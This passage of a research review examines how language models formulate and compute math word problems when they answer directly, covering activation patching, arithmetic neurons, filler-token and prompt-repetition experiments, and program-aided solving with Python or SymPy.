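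This is some support for using letter problems to test formulation. Llama evidently represents an operation in much the same way for letters and numbers, and the minus sign is already present in its state before it writes the "x". So on one-step problems, the model does form the relation internally when it answers directly, which the formula scores alone could not show.

However, choosing the operation is only part of formulation. In all the examples that Cheng and colleagues print, the formula uses every number, in the order in which the numbers appear. We therefore can't tell from these examples whether the patch transfers a full relation ("subtract the second number from the first") or just a minus sign. Formulation is harder in SVAMP because a solver often has to work out which numbers to ignore.

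### The same order in other models

Cheng and colleagues found the same order in two Qwen models, though at different depths.

| Model | Layers in total | Operation | Start of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 13–14 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 18–20 | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 29–32 | 36 |

Llama settles the operation less than halfway through its layers, while both Qwen models do so about two-thirds of the way through. The Qwen results need a little more care because Qwen models split numbers into single digits. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) points out this difference from Llama-3, which has one token for each small number. When the answer is 18, Qwen's first forward pass produces only the "1".

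Mamidanna and colleagues found independent evidence of the layers at which the numbers reach the last token in Llama-3 8B. They used bare sums of the form A + B + C and replaced the states in the first 15 layers with averages over many similar sums, so that no token could pick up information about the other numbers. They then let the last token receive information from the other tokens only in layers 15 and 16, the same layers in which Cheng and colleagues saw the numbers arrive. This restricted network still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full network solved.

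The full network solved 99.8% of problems in which John has A cookies, Jane has B, and the question is how many they have together. The stripped-down network kept only 0.5% of those correct answers, but it kept all of the full network's correct answers when the prompt read "The sum of A and B is". So the network needs to exchange information between words and numbers in the early layers to solve a story problem, but not to solve a bare sum. Perhaps it has to link each number to its owner or object first. Whatever this early work is, it is part of formulation and happens before the layers that Cheng and colleagues identified.

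### How the network computes the result

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how a network produces an answer once the operation and the numbers are in place. They tested Llama-3 8B and three other models on bare two-number calculations such as 226 − 68. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal state. The probes could recover the correct answer from the state at the last token starting at layer 16, which is roughly where Cheng and colleagues place the start of computation.

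Nikankin and colleagues traced the answer to about 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, in the middle and late MLP blocks. Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. The correct answer, 158, gets the highest score because many such neurons each raise its score a little. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and it does not resemble the column method taught in school.

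In a test of this explanation, switching off all the neurons that followed a given pattern reduced accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The remaining neurons, which follow other patterns, presumably prevented a larger drop.

This suggests why computation is fragile in direct answering. The result comes from many small contributions, and Nikankin and colleagues found that the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on sums the model got wrong. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to that operation, so the network has to register the operation before these neurons can contribute to the result.

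In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether three Llama-3 models use the same neurons for one-step calculations written as bare arithmetic, stories and Python code. They found a shared core of arithmetic neurons, with the greatest overlap between formats when they counted the top 50 to 100 per layer. When a model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures for addition and subtraction.

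Naganna and colleagues conclude that such failures don't come from separate arithmetic machinery for each format. That seems right, and it fits the idea that formulation feeds a common computation stage. The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks, though, because the successful run had already done the same calculation. The copied activity may therefore have contained much of the answer, as a late patch does in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

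### Problems with two operations

Llama-3 8B solved only 16.5% of the two-operation stories, such as one where someone has x stamps, gets y more, and loses z. Cheng and colleagues therefore report the two-operation measurements only for the Qwen models, and they barely discuss the plots. Their detailed account of layers 13 to 18 covers only one-step problems.

The 16.5% is itself surprising if computation is the main obstacle. Mamidanna and colleagues gave Llama-3 8B bare sums with the same four combinations of plus and minus:

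| Bare sum | Accuracy of Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% |

The average is about 74%, with numbers up to 100 rather than 50. If the model did arithmetic equally well inside a story, arithmetic errors would cause it to fail on only about a quarter of the problems. Most of the failures would then have to come from formulation or from the difficulty of fitting both stages into one pass. Cheng and colleagues concluded the reverse from GSM8K.

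The comparison is too loose to settle the matter. Cheng and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Llama, while Mamidanna and colleagues seem to have used the base version, with different prompts. Scores on bare sums also depend heavily on format. The slightly newer Llama-3.1 8B got 95.6% on A − B − C but only 51.8% on the easier A − B, which had different spacing. To settle it, someone would need to give one model both the stories and the matching sums under the same instructions. Cheng and colleagues have the data to do this, since every template comes with its formula.

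It is also unclear whether the network solves a two-operation problem one operation at a time. If it did, one might expect the value of A + B to appear somewhere before the final answer. Mamidanna and colleagues' stripped-down network could not combine two numbers at any token before the last, yet its accuracy on A + B + C hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the network doesn't work out A + B at an earlier token and then add C. It could still do the two additions in successive layers at the last token.

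*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) looked directly for the intermediate value a + b as a model solved stories of the form a + b − c, such as one in which Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. The model, Ouro, passes its input through the same layers several times. It answered 66% of the stories correctly in one experiment and 60% in a second with new wording. In both experiments, a probe could not read a + b from the model's state just before the answer began.

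Even a successful probe would not by itself have shown that the network computed a + b. Because a + b equals the answer plus c, a probe could read it from a state that contains only the answer and a copy of c. The second experiment added controls for this. A failed probe doesn't prove that a + b is absent, since the network could store it in a form the probe can't detect. Still, there is little evidence so far that a model answering a two-step story directly first computes the intermediate result a person would write down.

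### Longer problems

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, show that a network can formulate a long problem internally. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on artificial problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. Solutions needed up to 15 operations in one set of problems and up to 21 in another. To keep the arithmetic easy, they replaced every result with its remainder after division by 23, so 17 + 13 is 7.

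The models almost never calculated a quantity they didn't need. If a problem gave X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2 and asked for Y, they would calculate X and Y but not E. This requires identifying the needed quantities before starting the calculation. Probes confirmed that the models did this by the end of the question, before writing anything. The probes predicted which quantities the solution needed with over 99% accuracy on problems no longer than those in training.

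Many of the models' mistakes also began at this point. Ye and colleagues examined altered problems where the model's solution included an unnecessary quantity. The probes had classified these quantities correctly in only about 17% to 49% of cases, compared with roughly 90% or more for all quantities. So when a model wrote an unnecessary step, its internal state had often already represented that step as necessary.

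However, these models wrote out their solutions and were trained on a very large number of problems in one fixed format. The probes show that a network can plan many steps before it writes the first, but not that a general-purpose model does this when it must answer immediately, or that it could carry out the plan in a single pass.

Qu and Gomes come closest to testing that. They analyzed 1,200 multi-step problems that Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, had answered correctly without written steps. At the last token, probes could detect the story's names and objects only up to layer 22. The numbers became readable at layer 40, and the final answer became readable later, between layers 40 and 80. Cheng and colleagues also found that the numbers appear before the result.

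Probes couldn't identify the choice of operations because a problem can have many equivalent formulas and the network might be using any of them. Qu and Gomes placed that choice at layer 36 with a patching experiment. They gave the model a problem with a worked solution that was missing its last step, and replaced the state at the end of that solution with the state from a matched problem whose solution was complete. Patching at layer 30 hardly changed the model's behavior (an effect of 0.08), but patching at layer 36 made it mostly treat the incomplete solution as finished (0.88). The evidence that the model plans before it handles the numbers therefore comes from problems with written steps, although the other stages were measured in direct answers.

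The analysis also covers only the problems that the model solved without written reasoning, about a quarter of the total. It shows that the stages occur in order when the model succeeds, but not which stage failed on the other problems.

Qu and Gomes examined wrong answers caused by a misleading clause. Patching traced the error to the layers between 22 and 36, before the numbers arrive, both when the model answered directly and when it wrote out a solution. They identified 297 attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention block) in those layers that were involved in reading the misleading clause. Switching these heads off reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 2% on ordinary problems that it normally solved with written steps. Switching off the same number of random heads elsewhere left accuracy at 98%.

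The two interventions also produced different kinds of mistakes. Two annotators read 60 failed solutions from each condition without knowing which heads were off. They attributed 91% of the failures to wrong or missing operations when the planning heads were off, and 10% when the random heads were off. In one problem, a fog bank takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a city that is 42 miles wide, so covering the whole city takes 5,572 minutes. With random heads off, the model chose the right operations but made a small arithmetic error and answered 5,570. With the planning heads off, it answered 398, the time for 3 miles, without scaling it up to the full 42.

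## Giving the model more computation but no written steps

If models that answer directly fail mostly at computation, more computation should raise their scores even when they write nothing down. Researchers can test this by putting extra text between the question and the answer. This text can be *filler tokens*, which are unrelated to the problem, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300, or *problem repeats*, which are extra copies of the question. The researcher supplies the text, so the model can't use it to record intermediate results.

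Both methods help many recent large models, though far less than written steps do. The gains fit the view that computation limits direct answers but don't prove it, because extra tokens may also help a model understand the problem.

### More width, same depth

The network runs each filler token through all its layers, where it can process information about the question and pass the results to later tokens. Counting to 300 therefore adds hundreds of positions where the network can do this. But no path from the question to the answer goes through more layers than before.

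Suppose a shop sells 12 boxes of 30 pens and 14 boxes of 25 pencils. Neither 12 × 30 nor 14 × 25 depends on the other, so the network can calculate both at the same time, at different tokens, and then add the results. But if someone's savings double, fall by $30 and double again, each step needs the result of the previous one. Extra tokens might make each step more reliable, but the network still can't start the third step until it has finished the second.

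In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved a precise version of this for an idealized transformer. With a fixed number of layers and any polynomial amount of padding, such a transformer can solve exactly the problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, whose gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Padding makes the circuit wider but not deeper. Adding depth requires running the network's state through the layers again. According to *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey of networks that do this, about (log n)^d rounds for an input of length n extend the class to TC^d.

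These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't imply that a particular model can't do eight steps of grade-school arithmetic without writing them down. Kurtulush calculated that a related theorem guarantees failure for Qwen2.5 7B only once the number of tokens in the prompt has more than 10³⁴ digits. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a network's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps, and calculates upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. These limits don't show how much of that depth a model has learned to use.

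That has to be measured. Kurtulush grouped GSM8K problems by the number of calculations in the reference solution and tested Qwen2.5 32B on each group:

| Calculations in the solution | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
| Written steps | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |

Direct accuracy barely changes up to three calculations and then falls by two-thirds. The last group has only 14 problems, so its 7.1% accuracy is one correct answer, but the two middle groups have 444 and 294 problems.

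Word problems aren't ideal for counting steps, because some of the calculations can run in parallel. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used a task whose steps are hard to run in parallel. In a graph, several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The model sees the graph's connections and the end of one path, and must name the first point on that path. The task contains no arithmetic, but the model has to trace the path back link by link. After training on final answers alone, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed up to five steps. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt with examples, managed seven with its reasoning switched off.

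In these figures, "managed" means only that a model did detectably better than guessing, which is a low bar. The figures also aren't a hard limit of the architecture. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps because their training included short paths as well as long ones. When models could write out their steps, they learned to trace 20 of them after only 20 training updates.

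### Early failures and a trained exception

Early tests of filler mostly found no benefit. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, cite 2023 experiments in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it on common question-answering and math benchmarks. GPT-4 gained about 10 points on GSM8K but showed no clear improvement on three other math tasks.

Pfau and colleagues asked whether transformers could use filler at all. They trained a small model, with 4 layers and 34 million parameters, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model reads a list such as 01, 10, 73 and 27 and must decide whether any three items add up to zero in every digit position, ignoring carries and counting 10 as 0. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

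Filler suits this puzzle because the model can check pairs of items in parallel, using each dot to add up one pair and search for a third item that completes the triple. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots, but without them its accuracy stayed low on the harder versions, even after five times as many training steps.

The model learned to use the dots only when its training data also included written solutions that checked the pairs in a fixed order. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as in most human reasoning, did not teach it to use them. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, although their architecture did not rule it out.

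### Greenblatt's experiments

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on two sets of problems and found that many newer models benefit from filler tokens or repeats of the problem without special training.

One set has 3,000 generated arithmetic expressions, each with five to seven operations on whole numbers from −99 to 99, although most models attempted only 600 of them. A typical expression is (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), which equals 2,034, where // means division rounded down. Five of its six operations form a chain in which each needs the previous result, so a model can do little in parallel except within each operation.

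The other set has 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from MATHCOUNTS, a US contest for middle-school students, and from Hungarian high-school contests. In one, the solver must find the number of ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The arithmetic is only 7 × 5 × 3 = 105, and the hard part for a person is seeing that this is the right product.

Greenblatt assembled this set because Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, correctly answered 80–90% of the problems in several well-known competition sets without written steps. Its accuracy on those sets was unrelated to the problems' difficulty, which suggests that it had memorized answers. On the new set, its accuracy fell as the problems got harder, as expected.

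Each prompt began with ten sample problems and their answers, without any reasoning. Greenblatt instructed the model to reply immediately with just a number. The problem came next, followed by either the filler or the repeats. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also started the reply with "Answer:" so that the model could not write anything before its answer.

| Model | Competition: no extra text | Filler to 300 | 5 copies | Arithmetic: no extra text | Filler to 100 | 10 copies |
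|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

Opus 4.5's 6-point gain from filler on the competition problems is very unlikely to be chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷), but it is only about an eighth of the gain from written reasoning. The model solved 90.6% of these problems when it could reason first.

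On the full arithmetic set, a second copy of the problem raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.2% to 55.1%. A third copy raised it to 58.5%, and further copies added less than 2 points. Accuracy was slightly lower with very long filler than with a moderate amount. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the earliest model with a measurable gain.

The filler tokens themselves improved Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems, rather than any signal that the question was hard and deserved a careful answer. Greenblatt tested this by changing the instructions. The model scored 51.1% with the usual explanation that the filler gave it extra space to process the problem, 50.4% without that explanation, and 51.1% when the numbers were called "distractor tokens". When the prompt mentioned filler but contained none, it scored 45.8%, almost the same as its baseline without filler. The content of the filler mattered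 little, since dots and lorem ipsum (meaningless placeholder text) worked about as well as counting.

An independent study, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), got nearly the same result. On 1,000 similar arithmetic problems generated for the study, adding a count to 100 as filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0%. Filler made of the word "pause" raised accuracy to 52.5% when placed after the question but did not help when placed before it (44.2%). This is consistent with the model using filler to work on the problem, because a token can draw only on the text before it.

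Filler can also lower accuracy. In Greenblatt's tests, a count to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53.2% to 31.8%, while repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%. Baherwani and colleagues found that lists of animal names cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 90.6% to almost zero, as the model abandoned the short answer format and produced long outputs. Gemini may have done something similar.

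### Better arithmetic or better formulation?

Greenblatt says that extra tokens might help only with arithmetic, even on problems where arithmetic is a small part of the difficulty for a person. The gains are small enough to explain without any improvement in formulation. Filler raised Opus 4.5's arithmetic accuracy by about a quarter. If it improved the arithmetic in the competition problems by the same proportion and left formulation unchanged, accuracy on those problems would rise from 45% to about 57% under the product rule. The actual rise was smaller, perhaps because the arithmetic in those problems is easier and leaves less to gain.

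Qwen3 235B fits this account less well. Repeats raised its score on the competition problems by 4.2 points (p = 0.00007) but did not improve its score on the generated arithmetic. GPT-4.1 showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Repeats may have helped these models with the easier sums in the competition problems but not with long expressions. It is at least as likely that repeats helped them understand the question.

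There is good reason to expect repeating the prompt to help, because a story usually comes before its question. When the network first processes "Dorothy has 50 pencils", it can't yet use the question to determine whether Dorothy's pencils matter. When it processes the second copy, it can. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this idea in early 2025 on seven models, which they asked not to reason. Across tests that included GSM8K, repeating the prompt significantly improved results for 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and made none significantly worse. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help.

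The most striking result from repeating the prompt involves only counting. When asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 21% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two. Repeating the prompt is therefore a poor way to test the effect of computation alone. Filler tokens are a better test because they don't present the story again, but the model can still use them to work out what the story means.

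In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) come closest to showing whether filler helps with formulation or arithmetic. They tested large open models on four tasks with known intermediate values. One task gave the model a set of equations, such as "ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21", and asked for a value such as 3da − 79. The model had to find the relevant equations but didn't have to formulate any. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61%, a far larger effect than any in Greenblatt's study.

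Another task asked for a letter in a name that the model first had to recall, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70%, so they can help with work other than arithmetic, though this task doesn't test problem formulation.

Brauer and colleagues also used the logit readings described earlier to examine what the network does at the filler tokens. For questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon, they looked for the two numbers and their sum. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the two numbers appeared at different filler tokens and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, the two numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had apparently retrieved both numbers but failed to add them.

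Logit readings alone can be misleading, so Brauer and colleagues also ran an intervention. For two questions that added the same number to different facts, they replaced the stored states at one question's filler tokens with those from the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. So the filler tokens hold information about the specific problem, and the model uses it.

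A gain from filler isn't enough to show that a model was short of computation. Baherwani and colleagues found that adding counting tokens as filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9% when the prompt contained no sample problems. When they blocked the filler tokens from receiving any information from earlier text, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The blocked tokens could not have done any of the multiplication, so the gain must have come from some side effect of their presence.

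To separate the stages, a researcher would have to add the same filler to three matched versions of each problem: the story, the bare arithmetic and a test of formulation. Greenblatt's two sets of problems aren't matched, and Brauer and colleagues didn't use word problems. The formulation test would also need a very short answer, because writing out a formula, as in Cheng and colleagues' tests, already gives the model extra tokens to work with.

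### Direct answers from newer models

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested date from 2024 and have at most 32 billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 larger and mostly newer ones, without filler as well as with it. A selection of their scores without filler shows how uneven direct arithmetic still is:

| Model | Expressions with 5–7 operations | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
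| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 99.3% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 42.2% |

Qwen3.5-397B multiplies four-digit numbers almost perfectly but gets fewer than one in five of the longer expressions right, even though their numbers have at most two digits. Kimi K2.5 shows the same contrast. These models seem to have more trouble chaining operations than doing any single one, which matches the sharp drop after three calculations in Kurtulush's results. The finding that computation limits direct answers to multi-step problems probably still applies to them.

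It may not apply to GPT-5.5, which is nearly perfect on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues caution that this model's interface did not let them start the reply with "Answer:", so they had to discard any output that contained written reasoning. This can inflate a score by leaving only the easier problems. It badly distorted their results for Claude Opus 4.6, which appeared to jump from 61.7% to 91.7% with filler. About 90% of its outputs in the filler condition contained reasoning, so the higher score comes from only the remaining 10% or so. GPT-5.5's error margin is so narrow that the researchers must have kept nearly all of its answers, so discarding can't explain its score. The result still depends on whether the setting that turns off hidden reasoning worked, which is worth checking because GPT-5.2 got only 23.2% on the same expressions.

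If GPT-5.5 really does this arithmetic without hidden reasoning, arithmetic no longer severely limits its accuracy when it directly answers word problems of similar length. Any large shortfall on those problems would then have to come from formulation, or from the difficulty of doing both formulation and arithmetic in one pass. Baherwani and colleagues did not test it on word problems. GSM8K would be a questionable choice for that test because it has been public longer than some of the competition problems that Opus 4.5 seems to have memorized.

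## Handing the model's plan to different solvers

Filler lets a model do more computation without writing out any reasoning. The opposite experiment has the model write out its full formulation, then gives that plan to different solvers to do the arithmetic. If the plan is right but the answer is wrong, the error is in the computation.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues ran this experiment in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024), published at ICLR 2025. They first tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found that written steps help mainly with mathematics and formal logic. To find out why, they had four of the models write plans as Python programs. A plan barely improved the answers that models gave immediately afterwards, which is strong evidence that computation limits such answers. Sprague and colleagues also conclude that written steps mainly help models carry out a plan, but that conclusion is less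 secure because writing a program helps with formulation too.

### One problem in five settings

In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says that 48 people attended a concert, and Kelly says that Courtney overstated the number by 20%. If Kelly is right, the true number times 1.2 is 48, so 40 people attended. A model's plan might look like this:

```
reported = 48
overstatement = 0.20
actual = reported / (1 + overstatement)
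```

| Setting | What the model writes | Who does the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 40 | The model, at once |
| Written steps | 1.2 times the audience is 48, so the audience is 48 / 1.2 = 40 | The model, in steps |
| Plan, then direct answer | The program, then 40 | The model, at once |
| Plan, then written steps | The program, then 1 + 0.20 = 1.2 and 48 / 1.2 = 40 | The model, in steps |
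| Plan, then interpreter | The program | Python |

A model that misreads the problem might take 20% off Courtney's figure and write 48 × 0.8. Python would then return 38.4. Since the interpreter makes no arithmetic errors, the model's score with Python mostly measures formulation.

Comparing direct answers with answers given immediately after a written plan shows how much the plan helps when the model must still calculate without written steps. Letting the model work through its plan in written steps shows what written calculation adds. Using Python to carry out the plan instead removes the remaining arithmetic errors.

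That last comparison is imperfect because the programs were probably not identical. Every prompt included solved examples, but those for the interpreter came from a different earlier method than those for the other two plan settings.

### What the plan and the interpreter add

These are the GSM8K scores:

| Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 20.1% | 39.1% | 32.8% |
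| Plan, then direct answer | 10.6% | 19.6% | 42.2% | 39.3% |
| Written steps | 56.2% | 86.4% | 96.1% | 94.2% |
| Plan, then written steps | 45.0% | 78.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Plan, then interpreter | 59.8% | 80.3% | 94.4% | 90.5% |

A plan raised the four models' average accuracy from 26.1% to 27.9% when they answered immediately. Ordinary written steps raised average accuracy to 83.2%. GPT-4o mini gained the most from a plan, 6.5 points, and the two smallest models did slightly worse with one.

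This is better evidence about computation than Cheng and colleagues' formula scores, because the relation is already in the text when the model begins its answer. Llama 8B's programs gave the right answer on 80.3% of problems when Python ran them, but the model was right on only 19.6% when it had to state the result itself. Different example prompts are unlikely to explain a 61-point gap, especially as the model reached 78.7% when it worked through its plan in steps.

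The plan also gave the models dozens of extra tokens in which to start calculating. The extra tokens evidently didn't help much either, which is consistent with early experiments in which filler tokens failed to help.

Sprague and colleagues ran the same settings on GSM8K-Hard, which replaces a number in each GSM8K problem with a much larger one:

| Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini |
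|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.9% | 4.4% | 12.8% | 12.3% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 3.0% | 5.5% | 15.8% | 17.4% |
| Written steps | 20.3% | 32.4% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Plan, then written steps | 18.7% | 32.4% | 49.7% | 51.5% |
| Plan, then interpreter | 44.2% | 57.9% | 68.0% | 70.4% |

The interpreter led by at least 18 points for every model. But on GSM8K, the original grade-school problems, it was best only for Mistral 7B, and the other three models did best with plain written steps. A capable model makes few arithmetic errors on these problems once it can write out its steps. The interpreter scored highest in 12 of the experiment's 20 combinations of model and problem set, which include three sets of logic problems.

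### Methods built to raise scores

The design comes from two methods published in November 2022, both meant to make models more accurate. In *PAL* (program-aided language models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) prompted a model with a few word problems and matching programs. For a problem in which Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the sample program names each quantity, multiplies 5 by 3, and subtracts the result from 23. The model wrote a similar program for each new problem, and Python ran it.

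Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) did much the same in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, whose subtitle gives the aim as "disentangling computation from reasoning". They point out that small error rates compound over many steps. A model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 in a row right.

Both groups mainly used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. On GSM8K, Gao and colleagues measured accuracy of 19.7% for direct answers, 65.6% for written steps and 72.0% for programs that Python ran. Chen and colleagues got 71.6% with their programs.

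Gao and colleagues then tested whether the improvement came from writing a program or from running it. When Codex wrote the program and stated its result without running it, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 23.2%. Sprague and colleagues later called essentially this setting a plan with a direct solver. It let Gao and colleagues use a method for raising scores to measure the stages as well.

He-Yueya, Poesia and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Math Word Problems by Combining Language Models With Symbolic Solvers*, found nearly the same drop with equations instead of programs. Codex's equations led to the right answer on 69.4% of GSM8K problems when SymPy solved them, and on 22.4% when Codex solved them itself.

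### A program is also written working

Sprague and colleagues found that a plan helped only a little, and they infer that written steps help mainly with execution. But a better plan can't raise the score much if the model then gets the arithmetic wrong. Testing whether writing out steps improves formulation requires cases where the model does no arithmetic.

Gao and colleagues provide such a case. They also had Codex write each solution as a single formula, such as `5 + 2 + 2`, instead of a program with named intermediate quantities. Python ran both. Together with their other results, this gives a rough two-by-two comparison:

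| Codex on GSM8K | Codex states the result | Python computes the result |
|---|---|---|
| No step-by-step program | 19.7% (no formula) | 47.8% (one-line formula) |
| Step-by-step program | 23.2% | 72.0% |

Writing a step-by-step program adds only 3.5 points when Codex has to produce the result, but 24.2 points when Python does. Codex does no arithmetic when Python produces the result, so nearly all of the 24.2-point gain must come from better formulation.

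Other studies found similar results. When Chen and colleagues replaced step-by-step programs with single equations, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.6% to 45.8%. On SVAMP, where most problems need one operation, it fell only from 85.2% to 81.9%. He-Yueya and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K fell from 69.4% to 57.5% when Codex had to formalize each problem in one step.

Computation is still the bottleneck for Codex's direct answers. Giving the arithmetic to Python while keeping the formula to one line raises accuracy by 28 points, compared with 3.5 for adding a program alone. The one-line formula is itself a little written working, so not all of the 28 points come from computation. Written steps help with both formulation and arithmetic, but the benefit to formulation is hidden until something else does the arithmetic. Because written steps help with formulation, Llama 8B's 80.3% with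 the interpreter doesn't show how often it forms the right relation when it answers directly.

The names of the quantities also affect accuracy. When Gao and colleagues replaced names such as `money_left` with single letters, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.0%. Adding comments that explained the letters raised it to 69.0%. Chen and colleagues found a similar drop, from 71.6% to 60.2%. The choice of names doesn't change Python's result, so the words must help the model keep track of what it is calculating. This is another reason to think that problems written with letters understate what a model can formulate.

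Whether the model writes its plan as equations or as a program also matters. He-Yueya and colleagues discuss a problem in which Bob tells Alice that if she gives him 3 apples and then takes half of his apples, he will have 13 left. The problem asks how many he has now. With Bob's current number as a, the story translates directly into (a + 3) / 2 = 13, so a = 23. A Python program normally has to calculate a from known numbers, which means working backward through the story. Codex did this incorrectly, writing (13 + 3) × 2 and getting 32. It formulated the problem correctly when it could write equations and leave the solving to SymPy.

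On 222 problems from algebra textbooks, Codex got 76.3% right when it wrote equations and at most 56.2% when it wrote programs. Software did the calculation in both cases, so the 20-point difference comes from formulation. A study that used only programs would have underestimated how many of these problems Codex could set up.

### Programs that fail to run

Sprague and colleagues count a program that Python cannot run as a wrong answer on both sets of word problems. This mixes coding errors with failures to understand the story. On GSM8K, 8.6% of Mistral 7B's programs could not run, compared with at most 1.5% for any other model.

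These failures can't explain why written steps beat the interpreter for the other three models. If all of Llama 8B's failed programs had contained the right formulation, its interpreter score would have risen from 80.3% to 81.6%, still below its 86.4% with written steps. The same is true of Llama 70B and GPT-4o mini. So all three models must sometimes write a program that runs but misrepresents a problem they can solve in ordinary prose.

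He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, found the same pattern with the larger GPT-4o. It solved 94.6% of GSM8K problems with written steps but only 87.7% when it wrote Python without a sample program. On GSM8K-Hard, it solved 75.7% with Python and 69.1% with written steps. He and Wang suggest that programs can miss facts that the story leaves implicit, which are easier to handle in prose.

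They also let the model try again, up to ten times, whenever its code had a syntax error. With Python, these retries raised GPT-4o's score on GSM8K-Hard only from 75% to 76%. With Prolog, a less common language built around logical statements, they raised it from 49% to 71%. The first Prolog score alone would have greatly understated how well GPT-4o understood the problems.

The interpreter's score is a poor measure of formulation unless the model is fairly good at coding. Gao and colleagues found that an early OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, solved 26.5% of GSM8K problems with written steps but only 8.6% with programs. Its successor, text-davinci-002, did better with programs, solving 65.8% compared with 46.9% with written steps.

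Once programs run reliably, their errors show where formulation goes wrong. Chen and colleagues examined 198 of Codex's failures on numerical questions about financial reports. The model had taken the wrong values from the text or tables in 47% of cases, set up the wrong calculation in 33%, and done both in 15%. They judged the model's answer to be correct in the remaining 5%.

### GSM8K-Hard and its answer key

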